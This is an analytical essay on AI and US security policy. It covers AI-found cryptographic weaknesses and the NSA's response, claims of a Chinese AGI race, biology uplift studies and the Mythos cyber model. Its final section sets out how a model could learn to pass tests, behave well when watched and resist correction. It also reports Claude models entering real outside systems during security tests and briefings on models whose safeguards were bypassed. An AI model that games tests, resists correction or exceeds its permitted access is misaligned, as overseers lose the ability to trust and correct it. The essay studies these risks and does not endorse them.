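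Outsiders could check these results. Cryptographer Matthew Green's blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) explains that anyone with the code could test the HAWK attack on a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result was harder to confirm because human experts often have to make sure a formal proof proves the right thing, even though a computer can check the proof itself.

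The companies handled their next findings very differently. On 2 December the NSA advised owners of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The agency said that AI companies had told the government of discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). It did not name the companies or the algorithms. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the advice that night.

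The NSA had also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's chief technical officer, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. Whitehouse saw no immediate threat.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the warning referred to their work (Anthropic, 2026). Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They had reported these promptly to the government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". The companies said the findings did not affect the new federal post-quantum standards. They brought forward their move to those standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

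### What unnamed sources added

The next day, VandeHei (2026) gave a more dramatic account in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. He wrote that private talks had begun in the summer, when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics relevant to encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause this work. VandeHei named no source for any of this, and he did not know whether all three companies had agreed.

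Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, goes further. It cites two unnamed people who said that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request. One of them said Anthropic had been waiting since October, and both said Google's work had almost stopped in November. They also said the NSA was considering three measures:

- security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive work on cryptography
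- a first look for the NSA at any significant code-breaking result
- limits on what ordinary customers can do with AI models in this field

On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The two accounts may partly concern different things, since an agency could ask for a halt to code-breaking research without slowing AI in general. The companies' public statements are consistent with a narrow restriction of some kind, but they don't confirm that the NSA asked anyone to stop. Anthropic and OpenAI said they were adding safeguards to both their internal and commercial models to stop them from helping to develop new attacks. Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies do such work and who sees the results.

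The number of articles makes the Axios account look better supported than it is. Alspach (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk*, repeated the claim about unexpectedly fast progress and credited it to Axios. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, also repeated it but warned that The Next Web had not verified it. All three articles therefore rely on VandeHei's account alone for that claim. The Reuters report is separate evidence for the pause, unless its sources also spoke to him.

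### How the message changed

| Date | Who | Description of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December | The NSA alone | "A significant threat", from the discoveries and quantum computers together |
| 2 December | The NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office | No "immediate and widespread threat" |
| 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | "No immediate threat" |
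| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | Not "an immediate threat to the public" |

All four descriptions can be true. The NSA protects information that may have to stay secret for decades, and it warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted material to read later. A weakness that nobody can exploit for several years is therefore serious for a spy agency but hardly urgent for someone paying a bill online. The officials did not make this distinction clear, and Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two American statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

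Press reports then dropped some of the qualifications. The Rupture Brief wrote that the NSA had called the discoveries alone "a significant threat", but in the text Tsai quotes, the phrase covers the discoveries and quantum computing together. Constantin wrote that the NSA had told operators of national security systems to adopt post-quantum encryption immediately, but the NSA had told them to accelerate a transition that can take years.

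Other news made the confusion worse. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes rumours in late November that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a mathematical problem with implications for encryption. On 30 November Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on the new post-quantum standards, which independent cryptographers considered impractical. Two days later the NSA urged everyone to move to those same standards because of weaknesses in older cryptography. Someone who read both announcements could easily conclude that neither the old nor the new cryptography was safe. The companies said on 5 December that the two sets of findings were unrelated.

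Investors had to guess whether the discoveries affected Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic-curve cryptography to prove who owns each coin, because nobody had said. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, warned people about "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". He said his company had received a briefing but he could not give details. Bitcoin's price plunged while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. After the joint statement, Bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. An unnamed American official told Axios that people did not have to hoard food.

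### What anyone could check

There is fairly good evidence that the discovery is real. Whitehouse confirmed it under his own name, and two competing companies reported weaknesses. But the British centre may have relied partly on what the NSA told it, and the companies have not said that they found the same weaknesses, so they may not have replicated each other's results. The eight companies' support is weaker evidence, because quantum computers already gave them a reason to recommend the new standards.

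The NSA's advice was also reasonable, for much the same reason. If the discovery proved less serious than it seemed, organisations would only have made a planned upgrade early.

The public does not know which algorithms are affected or how much an attack would cost. VandeHei's phrase about "enough compute" gives no amount and leaves open whether the companies would need the computing power to discover an attack or to carry one out. A briefer who told an official that a company "plausibly could" break encryption would have to answer these questions before the official could plan anything.

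The warning reached the people who had to act, and the NSA clearly took it seriously. Outsiders cannot confirm that it arrived promptly, because the companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. The companies have good reason to keep their methods secret. Whether they should also withhold the dates is harder to judge, because releasing them might show a rival how quickly the models are improving but would also let critics check the companies' account of their own conduct.

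### Why companies might tell the government first

Security researchers usually tell whoever can fix a flaw before they tell the public, because publishing a new attack gives it to criminals and foreign spies before anyone can prepare. For an ordinary software flaw, that is one company, which can release a patch. A weakness in the mathematics behind a cryptographic system can't be patched, so a vast number of organisations have to replace the system, and they need a reason to hurry that doesn't reveal how to attack them.

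The NSA is a sensible agency to brief first because it can check the claim. VandeHei argues that no other federal agency has the skills and staff to test the best models and handle a sudden encryption crisis. He also reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' results.

One risk of this arrangement is that a codebreaking agency might keep a new weakness secret for its own use. In this case the NSA helped warn the public, and VandeHei says it did so sooner than the companies expected. This is some evidence that private disclosure worked as it should, although outsiders cannot know whether the agency withheld anything.

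These arguments support withholding the details of an attack while defenders prepare, but they offer much less support for secret rules governing companies' research and model releases.

### The case against unpublished rules

VandeHei compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime" and writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, which he does not name. He may partly mean the public restrictions on Anthropic's models and GPT-5.6, or there may be other, undisclosed cases. He approves of the NSA's approach, but a company that believed officials had wrongly held back its model would find it hard to win public support if it could not cite the rules.

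Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stricter rules, objected to the August review because "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the think tank R Street, who opposes stricter rules, calls the review a "de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than President Biden's approach. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to conduct the review so that people can see and question its work. These critics disagree about how much to regulate AI, but they agree that the government should publish the rules.

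Smaller companies have a more practical complaint. According to Nolan's source, officials explained the review to only a handful of companies. The rest do not know which models it covers, or which "trusted partners" get early access to the most powerful ones. Companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are unsure whether they can submit them. Some fear that customers will prefer closed models because the government seems to have approved them.

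Being left out could also help these companies, since they would face fewer delays. Nobody has yet shown that customers are switching because of the review. But the largest developers helped shape a system that their competitors cannot read, which would be a problem even if every official acted fairly. The exclusion also leaves a large gap in the review, because the models that most worry US officials include open-weight ones from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

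Companies and independent experts have also objected to the reported limits on cryptography research. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports similar objections from large companies and other independent experts. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries.

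One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. The two figures can't really be compared, because the 90 days refer to the models' general abilities and the two months to one field of research. They therefore don't show that the pause used up two-thirds of the American lead. The critics' argument also depends on how much a pause protects against theft. If Chinese spies would otherwise steal the results, a pause might slow China down too.

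Clearances would be especially awkward for foreign researchers, whom American AI companies employ in large numbers. The other Reuters source said the government might classify some of these researchers' own work and bar them from reading it. Reuters could not establish whether the NSA meant its proposals as formal requirements, or which agency would enforce them.

The administration could answer some of these complaints without helping an attacker. It could keep the test questions and the details of any weakness secret, but publish the definition of a covered model, the names of the reviewing agencies and their permitted grounds for requesting a delay. A small company would then at least know whether the review applied to its next model.

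## The claim that a rival is racing to build advanced AI

Opponents of limits on AI research often argue that any delay would help China, as critics of the NSA's reported pause on cryptography research did in December 2026. They are drawing on a broader argument that American officials have heard in several versions since 2017:

1. China is trying to build AI that matches or exceeds humans at every mental task.
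2. Whichever country builds it first will gain a decisive advantage.
3. The United States must therefore go faster.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans at every mental task, and superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability. Someone could accept that China wants AGI and that being first would matter, but still reject the conclusion that the United States should sprint to build it, because that might make China sprint too.

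### Altman's meetings in 2017

In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly warned American intelligence officials that an "AGI Manhattan Project" was under way in China, and said that OpenAI could keep pace only with billions of dollars from the government. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) attributes this account to Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's investigation for the New Yorker, which also described colleagues' doubts about whether they could trust Altman.

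When the officials asked for evidence, Altman replied, "I've heard things," according to Kanchwala's *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (2026). He made similar claims at several meetings and promised proof, but never supplied it. Intelligence officials investigated and found no evidence of such a project. One later said of the claim, "It was just being used as a sales pitch." TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* reports that Altman called the New Yorker article "incendiary," but that does not settle what he told the officials.

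If the account is accurate, this was threat inflation, because Altman presented a rumour as fact and could not support it when asked. It is harder to show that he lied. China did publish a national AI plan in July 2017, and he may have heard an exaggerated version of it. But Kanchwala writes that he stressed national competition to officials and international coordination to audiences worried about safety. Someone at OpenAI, possibly not Altman, also proposed letting countries such as China and Russia bid against each other for its technology, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of Chinese AI.

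The officials handled the claim well. They asked for the evidence and then looked for it themselves.

### From competition to a race for AGI

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), several of whose members had business interests in AI, made a milder claim. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that they took seriously "China's ambition to surpass the United States as the world's AI leader". They had good reason to, since the Chinese government had announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. They called for $40 billion for AI research and perhaps $35 billion for making chips, but their letter did not mention AGI. In the executive summary of its *Final Report*, the commission said the contest was not like "the space race to the moon", because AI was not a single breakthrough.

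Over the next few years, researchers who had worried about anyone misusing advanced AI began to worry specifically that China might reach AGI first and gain "unspecified advantages", according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, some of President Biden's officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever got it first would dominate permanently. This history comes from Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which discloses that the publication's main funder is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy.

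Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the argument to a wide audience in June 2024 with his essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought superintelligence might well arrive before 2030, warned that "the free world's very survival is at stake", and called for a trillion dollars of computing and energy infrastructure. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to wake up to AGI. This forecast of what the party would want implies that it had not yet fully grasped the stakes.

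Aschenbrenner soon launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, and Transformer reports that it now manages over $1.5 billion. He gains if governments and companies follow his advice. But he criticised OpenAI's security in an internal memo before he had a fund, which is some evidence that he was sincere.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) proposed multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a Pentagon rating to give the project's orders priority. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

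The commission had plenty of evidence that China wanted to lead in AI. It cited the 2017 plan, more than $150 billion of state-led investment in chips since 2014, and a target of raising national computing power by half between 2023 and 2025. But Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* points out that AGI appeared only in the report's recommendations. The newsletter found nothing in the 793 pages to support Helberg's claim, though it did not rule out that he was right.

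The commission's definition of AGI was also inconsistent. It covered systems "as good as or better than" humans but required them to beat the best humans at every task, so Congress could not have told when the project had succeeded.

The commission's findings also fit the recommendation poorly because it judged that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, and that China was unlikely to catch up on its own in mass-producing high-end AI chips. A country may want to protect a lead, but a lead does not in itself justify a crash programme. When Axios (2025) asked about the plan, commissioner Michael Kuiken said AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and compared the effort to the Apollo programme. NSCAI had rejected that kind of comparison.

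### Gladstone AI's evidence

The most specific evidence came from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises on AI and national security. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year and concluded that the race was "already on". They cited a Chinese announcement of 1 trillion yuan for AI infrastructure, which they valued at about $275 billion after adjusting for lower Chinese prices. At the ordinary exchange rate, it was worth about half that.

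They also collected reports about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had matched OpenAI's best publicly available model on many benchmarks in January 2025. DeepSeek had reportedly made some employees hand in their passports because they might know state secrets. Local officials had told headhunters to stop approaching its staff, and investors had to go through the provincial party committee.

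These reports show that Chinese officials regard DeepSeek as a national asset. They are weaker evidence of a state project to build superintelligence, since a government might guard any valuable technology company this way. The Bank of China, a state-owned commercial bank, announced the 1 trillion yuan, so it was probably finance for many companies and not the budget of one project. Harris and Harris wrote only that the investment "could be viewed as" a first move towards a national strategy.

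President Trump's advisers have since used "race" to mean a contest over whose technology the world uses. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, dismissed imminent AGI as "a distraction", and David Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. An official who hears that China is racing therefore needs to ask what it is racing to do. Chinese exports of AI models, for example, would be good evidence that China is competing for customers but poor evidence that it is racing to build AGI.

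### What the Chinese government wants

Most of what the Chinese government publishes on AI is about using it across the economy. An expert told Congress, in testimony published by the American think tank Brookings, that Chinese policymakers' goal "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI in manufacturing, health care, research and government. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project would require.

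Spending fits this reading too. Zhipu, a Chinese company that wants to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion, whereas Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Steve Hsu visited investors, researchers and officials in Beijing and Shanghai in 2024 and found no interest in an AI arms race. According to a comment by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, reprinted in Obsolete, the people Hsu met were quietly confident that China could copy any American breakthrough within a few years and sell it more cheaply. Hsu's account carries some weight because it goes against his long-standing prediction that China would overtake the West in technology.

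The best reply is that China can pursue both AGI and the wide use of AI. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that the government is combining them in a single state-directed effort. It notes that the 2017 plan already listed "general artificial intelligence" among the theories and models to develop.

Part of this disagreement comes from translation. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that outperforms people at everything. An American reader may think a Chinese official is describing a plan to build superintelligence when the official means versatile software. Readers cannot tell from the term alone which meaning an official intended.

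A second reply is that companies can race without being ordered to. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Their companies spend less partly because they have less capital and fewer advanced chips, and DeepSeek's chief executive has called American export controls the main limit on Chinese progress. If Chinese companies are holding back because they lack chips, their plans could change quickly once they get more.

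China could also be hiding a project, as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme. But everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that an American superintelligence project would use too much energy to conceal, and the same should be true of a Chinese one. The absence of any sign of a Chinese project is therefore evidence that none exists, though China has so much spare electricity and builds so many data centres that a large project might be hard to pick out.

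Evidence from 2026 supports both sides a little. In March the Chinese government released its 15th Five-Year Plan, which includes a line on exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence". Critics of the race argument can no longer say that China's main plans ignore AGI, but a promise to explore paths is much less than a crash programme.

The same month, the commission that had proposed the American Manhattan Project published a research paper describing a different kind of Chinese advantage. According to USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), openly released models need less computing power to use, so Chinese factories can adopt them widely and generate industrial data that rivals lack. Limits on the chips used to train models may not prevent this. China could therefore become a stronger competitor without trying to reach AGI first, and its army and security services want AI in any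 case.

There is good evidence that the Chinese government wants to lead the world in AI and that some Chinese companies want to build AGI. But none of the American reports since 2021 offered good evidence of the state crash programme that Altman described.

### Whether being first would be decisive

The strongest reason to expect a decisive advantage is that AI could speed up AI research. Harris and Harris describe a future in which millions of AI agents do this research at computer speed. A country that reached that point a few months before its rivals might then extend its lead each month, which no country could do with missiles. Harris and Harris expect the winner's advantage to be decisive and "possibly permanent".

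Gwern asked what a country would do with a one-year lead in AI. It could attack Chinese computers, bomb data centres, sell China access, or enjoy faster economic growth until China caught up. A government unwilling to attack would gain a head start but no lasting control. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from building one.

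Experts have not agreed on how AGI would affect international security. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, collects papers that consider whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive capabilities. If it mainly spread those capabilities, being first would offer limited protection.

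The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December 2026 make the idea of a military advantage more concrete. If only one government found such a weakness, it might read its rivals' secrets. The rivals could move to newer encryption, however, so the advantage might be large but temporary.

Also, being first would help only if the builder could control the AI. AI safety researchers who spoke to Harris and Harris typically put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence at between 10 and 80 per cent. These are informal guesses from a small group, but anyone who accepts even the lowest figure has to treat it as a reason not to go faster.

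### Whether the United States should go faster

The value of an American crash programme depends on what China is doing already and on how it would respond. Suppose officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that China has a crash programme. If it does, the United States would reach AGI first 70 per cent of the time at its current pace, and 90 per cent of the time with a crash programme of its own. If China has none, the United States would be first anyway. But if China has no programme, an American one has a 50 per cent chance of provoking it to start one, which raises the overall chance of a Chinese programme to 60 per cent. The chance that the United States is first is then:

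- without an American crash programme: (0.2 × 0.7) + (0.8 × 1) = 94 per cent
- with one: (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 1) = 94 per cent

The United States would have tripled the chance of a two-sided race and gained nothing. If officials instead start out 80 per cent sure that China has a crash programme, an American one raises the United States' chance of being first from 76 to 91 per cent. These invented figures show how much the case for speed depends on evidence about Chinese intentions.

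Harris and Harris accept that an American project would lead China to accelerate and to try to sabotage it. They answer that China is already pushing so hard that it could do little more. If an American programme provoked no response, it would raise America's chance of being first to 98 per cent even in the first example. Their case therefore depends on the same uncertain evidence from DeepSeek and the Bank of China.

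China has responded to foreign advances before. When Google's AlphaGo program beat the country's best Go player in May 2017, Chinese commentators called it a "Sputnik moment". The national AI plan followed two months later, though officials had probably begun work on it earlier. American language may also matter. The Trump administration opened its AI plan of July 2025 by declaring a race for "global dominance". The researcher Samm Sacks told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai that month complained that this made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China. This is one person's account, but it is plausible that claims about a race could help start one in this way.

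A person can believe in the race without concluding that the United States should simply go faster. Harris and Harris think Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories, so faster research would help China as much as the United States until the laboratories are secure. They therefore put security before speed. They also want better intelligence on Chinese progress, partly so that the United States could choose not to build superintelligence at all if it seemed uncontrollable.

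### How far the missile gap comparison goes

Critics often compare the AGI race to the missile gap, and the evidence has a similar weakness in that it is much stronger about capability than about intention. Anyone can test the models that Chinese companies release, but the tests cannot show what the Chinese government plans to do with later models.

Many of the people making the claim stand to gain from it, as the Air Force did. Palantir and Scale AI, which both sell AI to the Pentagon, cited China when they pressed for more military spending on AI, and both won large contracts. Companies have used the same argument against regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website that said a California safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". That November OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, spoke of a "compute gap", although USCC found the same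 month that the United States had more computing power than China.

These interests favour different policies, however. Anthropic wants tighter limits on selling chips to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that America wins by selling its technology abroad. Belief in an AI race can therefore be used to argue for or against export controls, whereas belief in a large Soviet force always helped the Air Force's case.

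The comparison fails most clearly on capability. The Soviet Union had only a handful of the missiles that Americans feared, whereas Chinese companies do release models close to the frontier, as DeepSeek did with R1 in 2025. The estimates cited in the dispute over cryptography research put Chinese models only 90 days behind. Kennedy claimed that the Soviet Union would soon be ahead, but most people who warn of an AI race claim only that China is close, which is true.

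Officials could watch for the steps that a Chinese decision to pursue AGI would require, such as gathering the country's best chips and researchers into one project, though no photograph can settle the question the way satellite images settled the missile gap. They could also ask Chinese officials directly. In the spring of 2026, the American and Chinese governments were considering formal talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side.

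## How AI risk arguments change when put in security terms

Officials readily listen to claims that China is racing to build AGI, because many of them run agencies that exist to deal with rivals. But most of the dangers that worry AI researchers don't depend on a rival. People who want officials to act on those dangers often describe them in security terms, which can change both the message and who deals with the dangers.

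Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde called this process securitisation in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1997). Someone with authority declares that a danger threatens the survival of something people value, such as a state or a way of life. Securitisation succeeds only if the audience accepts this claim. Officials can then justify measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy or emergency powers, and the issue passes to the people who handle threats.

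Buzan and his colleagues set aside the question of whether the danger is real. Securitisation therefore differs from threat inflation, since people can securitise an accurate warning. Later scholars added that securitisation can happen through routines such as clearances and classified tests, without anyone declaring an emergency.

Some AI risks should be easier to frame as security threats than others. Security bodies probably respond best to a danger that involves an enemy and a weapon, and that they already know how to counter.

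| Danger | Enemy | Weapon | Response that agencies already had |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps someone make a biological weapon | Terrorists, hostile states | A virus or toxin | Biodefence, controls on dangerous germs |
| AI finds ways into computer systems | Criminals, foreign spies | Software that exploits a flaw | Patching, network defence |
| Developers lose control of an AI | None outside the company | Whatever the AI can reach | None designed for it |

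President Biden's executive order of October 2023 named three dangers when it defined the AI models that most concerned the government. These were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control. The order also called for studies of biological risk and set a reporting threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but it set no separate threshold for loss of control.

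### Biology, from the Senate to the laboratory

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that chatbots could already supply some of the missing steps in making a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that they would supply all of them within two or three years. A month earlier, Emily Soice and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had described a class exercise in which, in an hour, chatbots suggested four potential pandemic viruses to students with no scientific training. The exercise had no comparison group, so it could not show how much the students would have found with a search engine.

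Researchers then began testing whether chatbots help attackers more than the internet alone does. In January 2024 RAND reported that teams planning a biological attack on paper produced plans that were no more viable when they had a chatbot as well as the internet. In May 2025 Anthropic nevertheless added stricter safeguards to its new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. This is a weaker claim than saying that the model was likely to do so.

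Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, made the comparison in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. Half the volunteers could use the internet but not AI. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including the Opus 4 series, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Nobody told either group which methods or materials to use.

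Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the result is so uncertain that AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded against 55 per cent, and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model.

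Specialists and superforecasters had expected 12 per cent of novices to succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it. They overestimated both the novices' ability and the help AI would give them, which suggests that officials had been hearing estimates that were too high for the models of the time.

The trial still does not settle how much risk later models pose. At the success rates it found, it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. Four in ten of the AI users never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine, and people may have since learned to use these systems better. The models have improved greatly too. By September 2026, in its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic was treating that model as having reached the company's threshold for help with known biological weapons. Hong and colleagues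 warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

In other ways, the trial was easier than a real attack would be. The volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the steps into one project. The two or three years in Amodei's forecast ended in July 2026, so a fair test of it would require repeating the trial with models from that summer.

Computer-based tests give a very different impression. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it. That figure is an odds ratio; average accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, or roughly 3.4 times. AI gave no advantage on one test, which required long written answers about virology. A briefer could therefore tell a minister either that AI makes novices four times better at dangerous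 biology or that it makes no difference in the laboratory, and cite a February 2026 study for either claim.

### Mythos and the charge of marketing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as better than human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model only to selected organisations, including Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could look for flaws before attackers did. Ten days later Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was planning to meet Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*). Less than two months earlier, President Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products.

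Anthropic and OpenAI also gave separate classified briefings to the staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. The briefings covered what the new models meant for critical infrastructure and a White House memo accusing China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models. Andrew Garbarino, the committee's chairman, said afterwards that such partnerships would help protect American AI as "adversaries like China" sought an advantage. Staff heard about China copying models and models finding flaws together, though these are separate problems.

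Members of the committee attended another briefing that week, on models whose safeguards had been bypassed. The presenters showed how a person might use them to plan a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger called it "very scary", and members said it made regulation seem more urgent. A live demonstration proves that a model can give a dangerous answer but, like the MIT exercise, does not show how much the answer adds to what people can already find.

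Some industry experts suspected that Anthropic was using fear to sell its Mythos model, since a product too dangerous to release sounds powerful. David Sacks, a frequent critic of the company, asked whether the warning was "part of their Chicken Little routine" but concluded that it was "more on the real side". He reasoned that as models get better at writing code, they also get better at finding bugs and combining them into an attack. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said Mythos was not a "special model" and that other companies would have similar ones within months, which a company interested only in marketing would probably not have said.

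The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos and found it a "step up" from earlier models, which were already improving fast. Boak and O'Brien quote the institute's finding that Mythos "can exploit systems with weak security posture". This is good independent support for the main claim, but shortening the quote to "can exploit systems" leaves out an important limit.

Later counts of software flaws also support the warning. The technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that more than 100,000 had been recorded by mid-November. VulnCheck, a security firm, attributed most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4 per cent, so the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled. The counts include flaws found by human researchers and by every company's models, so they do not show how much Mythos contributed.

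Repairs have been much slower. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4 per cent of the total had been repaired. Officials briefed in April on what the model could find also needed to hear how few people were available to fix the flaws.

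The accusation that Anthropic was marketing is weak. The company did gain publicity, but its central claim held up in an outside test and is consistent with what happened to software over the next seven months.

### Losing control of an AI

The argument that people could lose control of AI starts with how companies build models. Developers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than by writing down its goals, and then infer from its behaviour what it has learned. It may have learned to do what they wanted, or only to do whatever earns a high score. A model with the wrong goal might still behave well whenever it recognised a test. It would also have a reason to resist correction, because a change to its goal would keep it from achieving the old one. If it were capable enough, people might be unable to stop it, even though nobody had meant any harm.

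Researchers disagree about how likely each of these steps is, and they have little evidence to settle the question. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of the subject "nascent" and says there are no established methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has simply taught the models to pass them.

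This risk is hard to present to a security agency because it comes from a product the government wants to buy, and the agency has no power to slow the product's development, which is the most direct remedy. People who brief officials therefore tend to emphasise a related problem that the agency can handle.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) warn in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that companies are not on track to control an AI that could replace their own researchers, and call for a pause followed by an international agreement. They add that China could probably steal the method for training such a model, and perhaps the model itself. An official who remembers only the warning about theft can treat China as the enemy and respond in a familiar way, by guarding the laboratories. Better security would help somewhat with the control problem too, by making it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere,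 but it would not change the model's goals. The official might instead decide that the United States must build the system before China steals it, and so treat a warning meant to support a pause as a reason to go faster.

Concern about sabotage can also replace concern about how little anyone understands AI models. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic partly on the ground that the company might alter or disable Claude, although the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Searching for disloyal suppliers cannot fix the underlying problem, because nobody fully understands how any of these models reach their outputs, including models from suppliers that the Pentagon trusts.

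Some events raise both security and loss-of-control concerns. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. A security team would want to know which systems Claude entered and who left the connection open, while someone worried about loss of control would ask whether Claude had signs that the systems were real, and what it did next. A government that treats the cases as a cybersecurity matter may fix the connection without asking about Claude's behaviour.

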